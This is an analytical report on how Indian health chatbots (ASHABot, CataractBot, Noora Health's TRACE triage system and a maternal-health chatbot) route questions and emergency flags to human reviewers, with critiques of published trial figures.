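Two Indian chatbots use the same open-source software, Microsoft Research's Build Your Own expert Bot (BYOeB), but involve staff differently. ASHABot answers health workers' questions and forwards a question to auxiliary nurse midwives (ANMs) only when it finds no answer. CataractBot answers questions from an eye hospital's patients and sends every answer to staff for checking. In the published trials, ANMs agreed on an answer to 7% of the questions ASHABot forwarded, while hospital staff checked about 92% of CataractBot's answers.

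### The path of a question through each chatbot

Khushi Baby, a non-profit that builds digital tools for state health systems, runs ASHABot on WhatsApp under the name ASHA Saheli, "a female friend of ASHAs". An ASHA can type or record a question in Hindi, or tap a suggested follow-up question. If she records a question, she gets a transcript so she can check it for errors. GPT-4 writes the answer from government guidelines and ASHA handbooks. If these contain no answer, she gets an "I don't know" message.

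The software then asks several ANMs whether they will take a question. Those who accept see the text and any recording, then type or record a reply. According to *ASHABot*, a language model then compares the replies and sends the ASHA the most common answer, provided at least three ANMs agree. If there are too few usable replies or a tie, the software asks more ANMs. Doctors on the research team approve any new answer before it enters the collection. The developers chose a vote because ANMs have much less training than doctors, and they forwarded only unanswered questions because ANMs are busy.

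CataractBot answers questions from people who are about to have cataract surgery and from the relatives who look after them. It sorts each question as medical or logistical and answers in about ten seconds from the hospital's documents. A question mark beside the answer shows that nobody has checked it yet. For medical questions, the patient's surgeon receives the question and the answer, and taps a button to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. A patient coordinator does the same for logistical questions, such as those about insurance or appointments.

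If the surgeon taps "yes", the question mark becomes a green tick. If the surgeon taps "no", the patient sees a red cross and a message to wait for a correction. The surgeon can write the correction in shorthand, such as "2 w" for two weeks, and the software turns it into a full answer with a green tick. The surgeon never sees this final version. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software had properly used all 60 corrections in a random sample.

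CataractBot also has time limits. If the first doctor hasn't checked an answer after three hours, the software sends the question to a second doctor, the escalation doctor, and notifies the first. After six hours it reminds both. At 8 am, noon and 4 pm, it sends both doctors a list of everything that has waited more than six hours. The same rules apply to the coordinators. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *CataractBot*, explain that surgeons can spend several hours in the operating theatre without looking at their phones. Hospital staff warned the developers that patients who had to wait for a first answer would phone repeatedly or search the internet, so the chatbot replies before anyone has checked its answer.

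The two designs leave different errors unchecked. When ASHABot finds an answer, it sends it directly to the ASHA, and no ANM sees it. One ASHA told the researchers that on a chaotic vaccination day she had swapped the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. She asked the chatbot what to do, it replied that she could give the missed vaccines the next month, and she stopped worrying. The advice may well have been right, but because the chatbot had an answer, it did not pass the mix-up to a supervisor.

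### Accuracy checks before the ASHABot trial

No one routinely reviews ASHABot's ordinary answers, so it depends heavily on testing. Khushi Baby collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, and the chatbot could not answer 76 of them. The team added documents on those topics and tested it again.

Between March and May 2024, test users, including Khushi Baby's field workers, put 374 questions to the chatbot. It replied "I don't know" to 75 and answered the other 299. The users rated 273 of those answers as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and nine (about 3%) as wrong. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in government documents, for example over a dose. Many of the "I don't know" replies came from language errors, such as when the software translated "ASHA" literally as "hope".

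The researchers also asked doctors, CHOs and ANMs to answer 50 questions, and had a language model score the chatbot's answers against theirs. The chatbot's accuracy averaged 88% against the doctors' answers, 94% against the CHOs' and 96% against the ANMs'. Two doctors then rated the chatbot's answers. One gave an average of 94% for 63 answers, and the other gave an average of 85% for 100. The averages may differ because one doctor was stricter or because they rated different answers.

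The team judged these results good enough for a trial. If the 3% error rate from the test questions held in the field, about 40 of the 1,348 clinical answers that the chatbot gave by itself were wrong. Staff monitored the messages throughout, but the study reports no error rate for them. ASHAs rated the answer helpful in 95.7% of their responses to a poll attached to a fifth of the answers, but an ASHA who does not know the answer to her question can hardly tell whether the chatbot's answer is right.

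### Nineteen answers in 107 days

The trial began in May 2024 in Salumbar, a rural district of Rajasthan, with 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs. In 107 days the ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. The software classed 1,612 of them as clinical questions. One ASHA sent 555 messages and two sent none. The chatbot had no answer to 264 questions, about one in six, and forwarded them to the ANMs.

For these 264 questions, the software sent the ANMs 6,915 prompts, or about four a day to each woman. If it had prompted each of the 15 ANMs once per question, it would have sent only 3,960, so it must often have prompted the same woman more than once about the same question. The ANMs accepted 1,491 prompts, about one in five, and sent 788 messages in reply, 244 of them from one ANM.

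The ANMs agreed on answers to 19 questions, so the ASHAs never got an agreed answer to the other 245. On average, an individual ANM took 31 hours to reply, and an agreed answer took 59 hours. The times varied widely, and a few very slow replies may have raised both averages. Still, Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* misleadingly says that the ANMs' combined answer arrives "within hours".

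The ANMs' failure to reply was probably only part of the problem. Each question drew 2.28 replies on average. If the replies had been spread at random, roughly four in ten questions would have had three or more, yet only 7% produced an agreed answer. Many replies must have conflicted or been of no use, and some ANMs wrote that they did not know. By the same rough calculation, more than nine in ten questions had at least one reply. Passing on the first usable reply would have given the ASHAs far more answers, and sooner, though some would have been wrong.

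The vote also gives less protection than three independent opinions would, because two of the ANMs were neighbours who discussed the questions and answered them on each other's phones. When one received a question about folic acid, they looked it up on Google together. If they gave matching replies, one shared opinion would count as two votes.

ANMs can also share a mistaken belief. The chatbot told one ASHA that people should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She had learned that the right time was at night after food, and her ANM agreed with her. The researchers judged the chatbot to be right. If the question had gone to a vote, three ANMs could have confirmed the wrong answer.

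Most ASHAs had found an answer elsewhere by the time an agreed answer arrived. For urgent questions, they turned to a handbook, the internet, an ANM or a doctor. One ASHA who had given an infant slightly too much iron syrup asked her CHO, who reassured her that an extra drop or two does no harm. Another asked the chatbot three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent families to the two she already knew. ASHAs who had asked only out of curiosity usually did not pursue the question.

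### Why the ANMs stayed silent

The researchers interviewed ten ANMs, all of whom had answered at least two questions. ANMs who ignored the chatbot completely may have had other reasons for doing so.

Most of the ten saw no reward, financial or otherwise, for replying. The chatbot added another online task to their work. Some also found the questions too simple. "Why do they ask such questions?" one said of ASHAs with years of experience. The chatbot's design may have made this worse, because 59% of the ASHAs' messages were taps on follow-up questions the software suggested. An ASHA can tap a question out of mild interest, but if the software finds no answer, it sends a long series of prompts to busy women. *ASHABot* does not report how many forwarded questions started this way.

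Other questions lacked details that an ANM needed to answer them. Some ASHAs asked for a dose without saying whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. One asked how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, and an ANM left this unanswered because a woman with a high-risk pregnancy may need bed rest. The ANM could not ask whether the pregnancy was high-risk, because the chatbot had no way to send a question back to the ASHA.

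Transcription errors added to the confusion. Voice messages made up 38% of the forwarded questions but only 27% of all the ASHAs' messages. In one case the software transcribed "BCG" as "BCC", and the ANM ignored the question because she thought it was about a vaccine she did not know. The recording might have cleared this up, but ANMs found it awkward to play recordings in public.

Fear of being judged also kept the ANMs quiet. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. Most ignored questions they could not answer instead of replying "I don't know", so the software could not distinguish a busy ANM from an unsure one. The vote reassured a few, who felt less liable for an answer that several women had given.

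ANMs who did make an effort learned little about whether their answers were right, because the chatbot thanked them in the same words for a correct answer, a wrong one or an "I do not know". They asked the researchers to show them the correct answer, or at least what other ANMs had written.

Some ANMs enjoyed the work, but a service for thousands of ASHAs cannot rely on a few enthusiasts. The most active ANM treated the work as a test of her knowledge, and consulted a hospital doctor when an ASHA asked about eye donation.

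### Why ASHAs trusted the chatbot over their supervisors

The chatbot gave immediate, detailed answers at any hour and did not scold. ASHAs tested it with questions they could already answer and checked some of its other answers with ANMs, doctors or handbooks. They found the answers correct and gradually stopped checking. The "I don't know" messages strengthened their trust by suggesting that the chatbot answered only when it had the information.

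The welcome messages also named Rajasthan's health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct." The ASHAs felt less sure of their ANMs, whom they considered only slightly better educated than themselves and had seen make mistakes. One ASHA had reported an ANM to a doctor for giving a woman a deworming tablet in the third month of pregnancy rather than the usual sixth. ASHAs said that if the chatbot and the ANM disagreed, they would be more inclined to follow the chatbot.

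This trust may be well founded for routine questions, given the test results. All except one of the ASHAs reported no inconsistencies in the chatbot's answers, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since the Rajasthan ASHAs whom Wadhwa and colleagues studied accepted most of the wrong answers in mock chats. Oddly, trust in the chatbot also means that when a question goes to a vote, an ASHA who doubts her own ANM may readily accept the opinion of three ANMs if it reaches her through the chatbot.

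Forwarding questions also conflicts with the privacy that ASHAs liked. They used the chatbot for questions they were embarrassed to ask a supervisor, but any it did not answer went to a group of supervisors. The researchers did not share the chats with the ASHAs' own supervisors, but an ANM who played a recording might have recognised the voice. One ASHA did not ask about a case of domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question to her.

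### CataractBot at a charitable eye hospital

The larger CataractBot study ran for 24 weeks at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, which is a charitable hospital, not a public programme. Its patients differ from the ASHAs in Salumbar. Coordinators invited people who used WhatsApp and were about to have surgery, and 84% of participants chose English. Of the 550 people who signed up, 318 sent at least one message.

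Users sent 1,992 messages, of which 1,797 had answers that needed checking and the rest were small talk. Five doctors and two coordinators checked 91.7% of these answers, after 160 minutes on average. About 149 answers went unchecked, including about 16 medical ones. In the earlier pilot, which had 49 patients and relatives, one doctor estimated that a reply took 15 to 20 seconds.

The staff corrected 14.8% of the medical answers and 28.1% of the logistical ones. Most corrections to medical answers added missing information. Only about 8% changed a fact, often to reflect a doctor's own preference, such as a ban on oily food after surgery. Sachdeva and colleagues found only five invented answers in the study. In one, the chatbot told a patient that the surgical team already had the test reports, although the chatbot had no way to check this.

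The share of answers that staff judged accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the corrections, which a senior surgeon reviewed and added to the chatbot's collection. This is plausible because the chatbot also sent fewer "I don't know" messages as the collection grew. But the study had no comparison group, and patients may have asked easier questions in the later weeks or staff may have become more lenient.

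Adding corrections also introduced contradictions. One doctor approved washing the hair ten days after surgery, and another changed this to two weeks. The senior surgeon added the second answer to the collection alongside the first, so the chatbot sometimes gave one and sometimes the other, and the doctors kept correcting it. In the pilot, the senior surgeon also approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and three people received it.

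The review worked least well for logistical questions, a quarter of which nobody checked. Most of the unchecked questions came the day before surgery, when patients wanted to know when to arrive. The chatbot had no access to the hospital's schedule, so it replied that it did not know, and worried relatives asked again. A coordinator could have looked up each arrival time, but the answer would have helped only one patient and could not be added to the collection. In about 18 cases, staff marked an answer as wrong but never sent a correction, so the patient saw only a red cross and a request to wait.

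Some answers came too late even when staff checked them. In the pilot, a relative pointed out that if a patient needs eye drops every two hours, a check that takes longer than that is useless.

### What might explain the difference

| | ASHABot | CataractBot |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for review | 264 unanswered questions | 1,797 answers |
| Reviewers | 15 ANMs | 5 doctors and 2 coordinators |
| Requests per reviewer per day | About 4 | About 2, not counting reminders |
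| Usual task | Write an answer | Approve or correct a draft |
| Replies needed | Three that agree | One |
| Time limit | None reported | Three hours, then a second reviewer |
| Result | 19 agreed answers (7%) | About 1,650 checked answers (92%) |
| Average wait | 59 hours | 160 minutes |

ASHABot forwarded far fewer questions than CataractBot but interrupted each reviewer about twice as often, because it asked so many people about each one.

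The two success rates are not directly comparable, because CataractBot's staff also approved many easy answers. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that each chatbot could not answer. CataractBot sent about 240 "I don't know" messages, close to ASHABot's 264. The hospital's staff marked about 145 of these as inadequate and then usually wrote to the patient, though some replies only asked the patient to repeat the question or send an identification number. The staff responded to well over half of the unanswered questions, while the ANMs agreed on an answer to 7%.

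Training probably accounts for part of this gap. The surgeons answered questions about an operation they perform every week, while the ANMs got questions on any subject. The ASHAs' messages ranged from HIV in pregnancy to government insurance. The hospital's staff also had a one-hour training session before the pilot, whereas groups of ANMs got about 15 minutes.

The surgeons also had a clearer duty to reply, because the question came from their own patient, whom they would soon operate on or had just treated. ASHABot sent each question to a group of ANMs without making any one of them responsible for it, so each could assume that another would answer.

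CataractBot escalated 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones to a second person. In the pilot, the escalation doctor and coordinator did 37.5% of all the checks, and without them many patients would have waited much longer.

Pay is a less convincing explanation by itself, because the hospital's staff weren't paid extra in the pilot either. An ANM may still need payment more than a surgeon does, since she earns less and has less to gain from the work.

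The studies cannot separate these explanations because the two chatbots differed in all of these ways at once, as well as in the number of replies needed and whether the reviewer started from a draft. The most useful evidence comes from within the hospital, where doctors and coordinators worked under the same time limits. The doctors left 1% of their questions unchecked and the coordinators 25%. Reminders and a shared employer are evidently not enough to get every question checked when the questions are repetitive and each answer helps only one person. However, the two groups had different jobs, which may also explain the gap.

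A programme could settle part of the matter with a simple trial that sends half of the unanswered questions to one named ANM, with a CHO as backup, and puts the other half to a vote. An outside evaluator would be preferable, because Microsoft's researchers and their partner organisations ran all three studies.

### ASHABot's expansion since 2025

ASHABot has grown quickly. Microsoft counted 869 ASHAs and 24,000 messages when the service ran only in Udaipur. *Domain Partners*, from A4I, a Bangalore programme that helps such tools expand, gives a figure of 2,800 ASHAs in two districts of Rajasthan and a plan to reach 11,000 within a year. *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a later talk by Ho and Jain, reports that more than 11,000 ASHAs in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra have used the service and it has answered more than 50,000 questions.

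That is only about five questions per ASHA. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 interviewees who had not used the chatbot in the past month, several of whom seemed to confuse it with other digital tools. The number of ASHAs who have ever used the chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how many rely on it.

The review step seems much the same. A4I says unresolved questions go to a panel of ASHA supervisors. In the talk, Mohit Jain of Microsoft Research says a pool of ANMs gets "every answer", which could mean they now check ordinary answers as well, but he may have been speaking loosely. There are no published reply rates or waiting times since the 2024 trial. If the trial's rates still applied, about 8,200 of the 50,000 questions would have gone to ANMs, and about 7,600 of those would never have got an agreed answer. A better collection of documents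 may have reduced both numbers.

Microsoft also says it plans to use additional language models to check quality. These might catch some wrong answers, but they would not give an ASHA a person to ask. Khushi Baby promises "a human on every escalation" for its newer AI projects, which include an automated call centre. ASHABot's trial had 15 people available for every escalation, so the promise means little without a time limit for replies and a published reply rate.

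CataractBot now runs in three hospitals, where more than 20 doctors check its answers for over 3,000 patients, according to Ho and Jain. To save the doctors work, a new step first shows the patient any answer a doctor has already approved for a similar question, and the patient says whether it is enough. The risk is that a patient accepts an answer to a question that only looks the same as theirs. Microsoft's *HealthBots* lists two related chatbots for hospital patients, one for people with cancer and one for people with diabetic eye disease, and clinicians also help review their answers.

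### Designing the handover

A programme for ASHAs should probably make one named person responsible for each question, with a second person as backup. The vote in Salumbar delayed the answers, blocked most of them, and could still have approved a wrong answer if several voters made the same mistake. A better-trained reviewer would more directly address the main argument for a vote, which is that a single ANM may be wrong. Questions about doses or unfamiliar medicines, such as the tablets that Meena's private doctor gave her, could go straight to the CHO, who can call a doctor. The ANM could take questions about local services and routine visits, which she probably knows best.

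Time limits should depend on how soon the ASHA needs the answer. CataractBot's three-hour limit is based on how long surgeons are in theatre. A question about hair washing can wait that long, but one about the next eye drop can't. When her question goes to a person, an ASHA could tap "today" or "this week", and a question marked "today" might move to the CHO after an hour. A time limit helps only if the backup is on duty, and in Salumbar no ANM replied after 5 pm. Mornings look more promising, since the ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 am and the ANMs sent 38% of theirs before 9 am. A paid hour at the start of the day would suit both groups.

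At the trial's rate, the chatbot would pass about 120 unanswered questions a day from 1,000 ASHAs to human reviewers. Assuming each reply takes five minutes, one reply per question would require about ten hours of paid time a day in total, and three replies per question would require 30 hours. The real need is probably smaller, because one very active ASHA inflated the trial's rate and ASHAs have asked far fewer questions since the expansion. *ASHABot* recommends a daily limit on the number of questions per reviewer.

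Developers can cut the work further by forwarding fewer questions. After a voice message, the chatbot could show the ASHA its transcript and let her correct it before anyone else sees it. It could ask whether a dose is for the mother or the baby. When it can't answer a question it suggested, it could ask whether she needs an answer before it prompts a reviewer.

Reviewers need an easy way to decline a question. A private "pass" button would send it to the next person at once and spare an ANM from admitting in writing that she does not know the answer. After each question, she should see the final answer and, if it differs from hers, an explanation of why. That would give her something in return for her time and help correct mistaken beliefs like the one about iron tablets.

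CataractBot's practice of answering first and checking later is riskier for ASHAs than for patients at home. A patient can wait for the green tick before washing her hair, but an ASHA may pass on the unchecked answer during a visit and leave. If a programme adopts this practice, the chatbot should hold back any advice on medicines until someone has checked it.

While the ASHA waits for an answer, she should know who has her question, when to expect a reply and whom to phone if the patient cannot wait. In Salumbar, the chatbot would have had to tell her that a reply was unlikely. If the time limit passes without an answer, the chatbot should tell her and give her the CHO's number, so that she does not keep asking the same question or rely on a guess when advising a family.

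## Flagging emergencies for nurses who can overrule the flag

Many questions that ASHABot forwarded went unanswered because replying was nobody's main job. Noora Health, a non-profit that works with Indian state governments, employs nurses to answer the medical questions families send it on WhatsApp. It struggles to find the urgent messages among the routine ones in time. Software flags the messages that look like emergencies, and a nurse can reject the flag or report an emergency that the software missed.

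### The service and its staff

Families first meet Noora Health in hospital. *A mobile messaging service for families on postnatal knowledge and practices* describes group sessions of 20 to 30 minutes in which health educators use flipcharts and videos to teach new mothers and their relatives basic care. The programme runs in district hospitals in nine Indian states. The Agency Fund's *Noora Health* explains that the non-profit trains public health staff to run it, so that governments can eventually take it over. After a session, families can sign up for follow-up on WhatsApp.

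Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* that the service receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. They work for Noora Health and The Agency Fund, so this is the developers' own account. The nurses answer routine questions themselves and refer emergencies for immediate in-person care.

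*Nurturing Capabilities* (Khullar, Nalin and colleagues, 2025) studied the service in 2024, when 16 nurses answered in six languages. A nurse could look up an answer in a set of common questions, ask the family for more details or pass the case to one of Noora Health's doctors. With the same number of nurses today, each would have about four minutes per medical query. The nurses aimed to reply within a day or two, which is far too slow for a woman who is bleeding heavily.

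At that time, about 80% of the roughly 10,000 messages a day were not medical, but mostly greetings, thanks and spam. The researchers helped build a filter, based on the language model GPT-4o, that sent only the medical messages to the nurses. It wrongly set aside about 1% of the medical messages. *Nurturing Capabilities* puts this at 100 messages a day, but that is 1% of all messages. Only about 2,000 a day were medical, so the true number was probably nearer 20.

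Noora Health considered even a 1% error too risky without a human check. Two tele-trainers, who normally teach families by phone, read the messages that the filter had set aside as non-medical and returned the medical ones to the nurses. This check proved useful at once, because the filter at first treated every voice note and photograph as non-medical, though most were medical. The tele-trainers also found questions that nurses had overlooked. Most of the screening programmes described earlier have no such check on what the software leaves unflagged.

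Having people read the discarded messages made it safer to use a cheaper model. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-4o cut the cost from $10 to $5 a day but raised the average share of medical messages discarded from 0.60% to 0.83%, or about five more a day. Without the check, the saving would not have justified losing those extra messages.

But the filter also shifted work onto the tele-trainers. The nurses' share of incoming messages fell from about 60% to 40%. The tele-trainers had coped when only half the nurses used the filter, but now they began to call their own messages "uncountable". One worried that if she took leave, her colleague would have too much to do. Noora Health added three more people. The nurses handled more queries than before but still had a heavy workload, partly because everyone, including the nurses themselves, now expected more of them.

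### From a list of danger signs to fixed rules

The emergency flag is a separate tool for the medical messages. In its first version, a language model read each message along with a list of danger signs, decided whether it was an emergency and wrote out its reasoning. The nurses could see the flag and correct it.

The main problems with this version were that nurses got too many false alarms and nobody could easily find out why. Staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time. Any change to its instructions could make it worse at something else, so the team had to repeat the whole evaluation each time. The clinicians judged urgency by combining symptoms with facts such as the stage of pregnancy, but nobody had written their method down for the model.

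The replacement, TRACE, separates reading the message from deciding what to do about it. Suppose Meena, now seven months pregnant, had enrolled with Noora Health for antenatal care and typed *bachcha move nahi kar raha*. TRACE would handle her message in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates the message into English: "the baby is not moving".
2. The model looks for symptoms in a vocabulary that Noora Health's clinicians wrote, which links 745 everyday phrases to 184 standard symptoms. It finds "reduced fetal movement".
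3. The model notes any context in the message, such as a month of pregnancy. The software also has Meena's stored profile, whose due date puts her in the third trimester.
4. A separate program applies the clinicians' rules. Under antenatal care, reduced fetal movement is not an emergency in the first trimester but is one in the second or third. The program flags the message.

A nurse then reads the message and decides what to tell Meena. TRACE never writes to patients.

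In the fourth step, the program applies 231 rules written by the clinical team, without using the language model. The same symptoms and context therefore always lead to the same decision. For 141 of the rules, one symptom is enough, such as a seizure. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. For example, burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever.

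Fixed rules can be too coarse. The second trimester begins at around 13 or 14 weeks, but most women first feel the baby move between about 16 and 24, so the rule will flag some women simply because it is too early for them to have felt movement. A nurse who checks the due date can clear such a flag. A missed flag is more dangerous. If a wrong due date in Meena's profile put her in the first trimester, TRACE would not flag her message. TRACE also cannot ask for missing details, as nurses are trained to do.

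### The test on 427 messages

Two of Noora Health's clinicians independently labelled 769 real messages in seven languages, using the same patient details as the software. The team used 342 of these messages to refine its instructions to the model and kept the other 427, including 147 emergencies, for the final test. The table converts the published rates into counts.

| System | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Precision |
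|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version: model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 | 65% |
| Model with the clinicians' written rules | 123 | 24 | 87 | 59% |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 | 62% |

Sensitivity on these messages rose from 0.565 with the first version to 0.810 with its replacement, TRACE, which caught 36 more emergencies but also raised 29 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting when a missed emergency can be fatal, but TRACE does not address the nurses' original complaint about false alarms.

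The middle row shows that most of the gain came from the rules. When Jagga and colleagues gave the clinicians' rules to a language model and let it make the decision, it did about as well as TRACE. The model caught four more emergencies than TRACE and raised 14 more false alarms, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The main advantage of TRACE's design is that staff can trace each decision to a particular step.

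The test included only 147 emergencies, so TRACE's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 87%. The two clinicians agreed on only 83% of the labels, and the senior clinician's label was used when they differed. Some of TRACE's 101 errors might have counted as correct if the other clinician's label had been used. Noora Health's clinical team both supplied the labels and wrote the rules, so the test measures how closely TRACE follows Noora Health's protocol, not whether the protocol is right.

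Results also varied by type of care. TRACE caught 29 of 32 emergencies among women already classed as high-risk, but 41 of 54 among those in routine antenatal care. After birth, nearly half its flags were false alarms. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but routine antenatal care deserves a closer look because it accounted for 13 of the 28 missed emergencies.

### Correcting the rules

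Jagga and colleagues traced four mistakes from the messages they had used to refine the system. In the first, a pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted "severe hypertension", but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was enrolled under general health. The clinicians could fix this by extending the rule to every pregnancy.

Another woman wrote that nine months were complete and the date of her operation had passed. TRACE missed this because its vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. The other two mistakes were false alarms. In one, a rule treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency, and the clinicians judged the rule too broad. In the other, someone asked what to do if a baby's lungs were swollen in the fifth month of pregnancy, and the model classified this as the mother having trouble breathing,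 an error for the engineers to fix.

To find the same faults in the first version, someone would have had to read the model's explanation and guess which part of its instructions to change. With TRACE, the clinicians added 48 rules themselves in the first months of use. It is unclear whether a second clinician has to approve a new rule. This would be a sensible precaution, since a bad rule affects every patient it covers.

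Noora Health sees an advantage in letting clinicians add rules without repeating the full evaluation. This is partly justified, because a new rule can't change how the model interprets messages, but the rule may still be wrong or flag far too many people. The team could check this with little work by applying the new rule to the symptoms that TRACE extracted from last month's messages, counting the extra flags and reading a sample of them. Adding a new symptom needs a fuller test, because the model uses the vocabulary to extract symptoms, and an entry for overdue pregnancy could affect how it interprets other messages.

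Rules also miss anything their writers did not foresee, such as the overdue pregnancy. A language model that makes its own decision might recognise an unfamiliar emergency. Noora Health could run both and flag a message if either raised an alarm, but the nurses would then get more false alarms.

Jagga and colleagues describe TRACE's cost as an obstacle to growth because it costs about one and a half times as much per query as the model with written rules. But at 50,000 queries a month, TRACE would cost only about $47 and the alternative $30, not counting translation. The ability to trace mistakes is easily worth the difference if clinicians use it.

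### What the nurses' overrides show

Noora Health began using TRACE in June 2026. Jagga and colleagues report that TRACE has since sorted 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) of them. Nurses marked about 5,080 of the flags (17.8%) as wrong.

In the test, 38% of TRACE's flags were false alarms. At that rate, about 10,800 of the live flags would have been wrong, more than twice as many as the nurses rejected. The gap could have several causes, with very different implications for patients.

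Ordinary live messages must have been easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test. In the test, TRACE flagged 73 of the 280 messages that were not emergencies, or 26%. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 26% of all live messages, even if none had been an emergency, but it flagged only 18.7%. The clinicians' later changes to the rules may also have helped. A lower false-alarm rate could explain the whole gap, but only if emergencies were common enough in the live messages, because the rarer they were, the larger the share of flags that were false alarms.

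Time pressure is another possible reason. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that hurried nurses can make mistakes or depart from the protocol when they correct a flag. A nurse with a few minutes for each message may let a doubtful flag stand rather than ask the family more questions to check it.

The nurses may also defer to the software, as the radiologists did when they accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. This is hard to tell apart from reasonable caution. A nurse who is unsure has good reason to leave a flag in place, because wrongly clearing it may leave a woman at home with a dangerous condition, while wrongly accepting it usually causes an unnecessary trip.

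If 38% of the flags were wrong, nurses let about 5,800 false alarms stand, and many of the families involved may have travelled to crowded hospitals unnecessarily. Noora Health could check this by having clinicians review a random sample of flagged messages without seeing the nurses' decisions. It is already setting up a process to check the clinical accuracy of nurses' overrides, but that has not yet produced results. Although nurses rejected 17.8% of the flags, the share that were wrong may be much higher.

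The same caution applies to using overrides to improve the system. If clinicians narrowed a rule whenever nurses rejected its flags, the habits of hurried nurses could determine what gets flagged for every patient. Noora Health avoids this for now by treating nurses' corrections as a rough signal and relying on clinicians' labels for its tests.

Jagga and colleagues also report that TRACE has run "without any increase in missed emergencies", but they give no figure for either system, and the claim rests on nurses' reports. Nurses see unflagged messages, though perhaps only a day later, and a missed emergency is counted only if a nurse recognises it and reports the error. Many could therefore be missed even if the number of reports stayed steady. If TRACE were as sensitive in live use as it was in the test, it would have missed roughly 4,000 to 5,500 emergencies since June, depending on how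 many of its flags were correct. Only a regular check of unflagged messages could show whether that estimate is close.

None of these figures measures whether mothers or babies were healthier. Noora Health plans a randomised trial of the WhatsApp service as a whole, so even a good result could come mostly from the nurses' advice or the weekly health messages rather than the emergency flag.

### Hindi and Telugu in Roman letters

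Many Indians type their own language in the Roman alphabet, as Meena did in the example. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects emergency sorting, using 3,153 WhatsApp messages from an unnamed Indian maternal-health non-profit whose size and history match Noora Health's. More than four-fifths of the Hindi messages and nearly three-quarters of the Telugu ones were in Roman letters, so a test that used only the native scripts would have missed how most of these people write.

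The researchers asked several language models to classify each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. They scored the models on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and precision. The best models' average scores were one to eight points lower for romanised messages than for messages in native script. The largest drop for a single model and language was 24 points, in Nepali.

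People who send romanised messages may have different problems from those who write in native script, so the researchers took 453 health questions, mostly in English, and had GPT-4o write each one in both scripts for all six languages. With the medical content held constant, the romanised versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average.

Four of the best models correctly identified almost the same share of emergencies in Roman letters (65.4%) as in native script (66.8%). The lower score came mainly from harmless messages. When these were romanised, the models called 25.2% of them too vague, compared with 12.8% in native script, and wrongly called 7.4% emergencies, compared with 3.8%. For a service like Noora Health's, the main effect would be extra work for nurses.

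This also weakens the most striking figure in *Script Gap*, an estimate that the problem could cause nearly two million extra errors at the non-profit. The researchers multiplied the 41 million people the non-profit has reached by the share of messages that are romanised and by an average penalty of 8.6%. Many of those people may never send a message, and most of the errors would not be missed emergencies.

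The cause of the errors varied by language. In romanised Hindi, the model the researchers examined had usually understood the message but put it in the wrong category. In Kannada and Telugu, it had usually failed to understand the message. TRACE's fixed rules can help with the Hindi errors because they take the final decision away from the model, but they can't help if the model has misunderstood the words.

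These results give some support to TRACE's translation step. When GPT-4o first translated romanised messages into English, its score rose from 75.9 to 78.9, and converting them into native script raised it to 80.1. But a system's overall score can rise even as it misses more emergencies. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to convert every message into native script and reason step by step before deciding. Its score on romanised messages rose to 77.7, while the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. It did best when it took this extra step only for messages it had first called too vague, catching 69.3% of emergencies.

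Noora Health should measure missed emergencies separately whenever it changes the translation step. It can't tell from its own test how many errors come from translation, because all the systems it compared used the same translated messages. TRACE caught 82% of emergencies in Hindi and 77% in English, so translation may not be the main problem there, but there were too few cases to be sure. Nurses can catch a bad translation if they read the original message before they trust the flag.

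### A pregnancy chatbot with no nurse to review its alarms

A separate WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women works without this safeguard. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it answers questions in English, Hindi and Assamese from approved guidelines. The chatbot first checks each message to decide whether the woman needs emergency care, same-day care or just an answer. In an emergency, it sends a fixed, expert-written message telling her to seek care immediately. It gives helpline numbers to users who mention suicide or violence at home. For same-day problems, it tells her to seek care that day and may add some information.

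The woman therefore has to reach a person herself, by finding a clinic or phoning the helpline, and the design includes no staff nurse to follow up. She gets the warning at any hour without waiting for a nurse, but nobody can cancel a false alarm before it frightens her or notice her emergency if the chatbot treats it as routine.

The two services also treat Meena's message differently. TRACE counts reduced fetal movement in the third trimester as an emergency, while the chatbot's written rules call for same-day care. The chatbot's language model has a separate instruction to treat no movement at all as an emergency, so it may raise the urgency when it writes its reply. TRACE has only two categories, so its clinicians have to decide whether a same-day problem counts as an emergency.

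People can challenge such choices when the rules are written down. In the chatbot's published examples, a severe headache with changes in vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy but only as a same-day problem after birth. The rating after birth looks too low, because pre-eclampsia can also begin after delivery. An outside doctor can spot this by reading one line of a table, whereas the same judgement inside a language model would be very hard to find.

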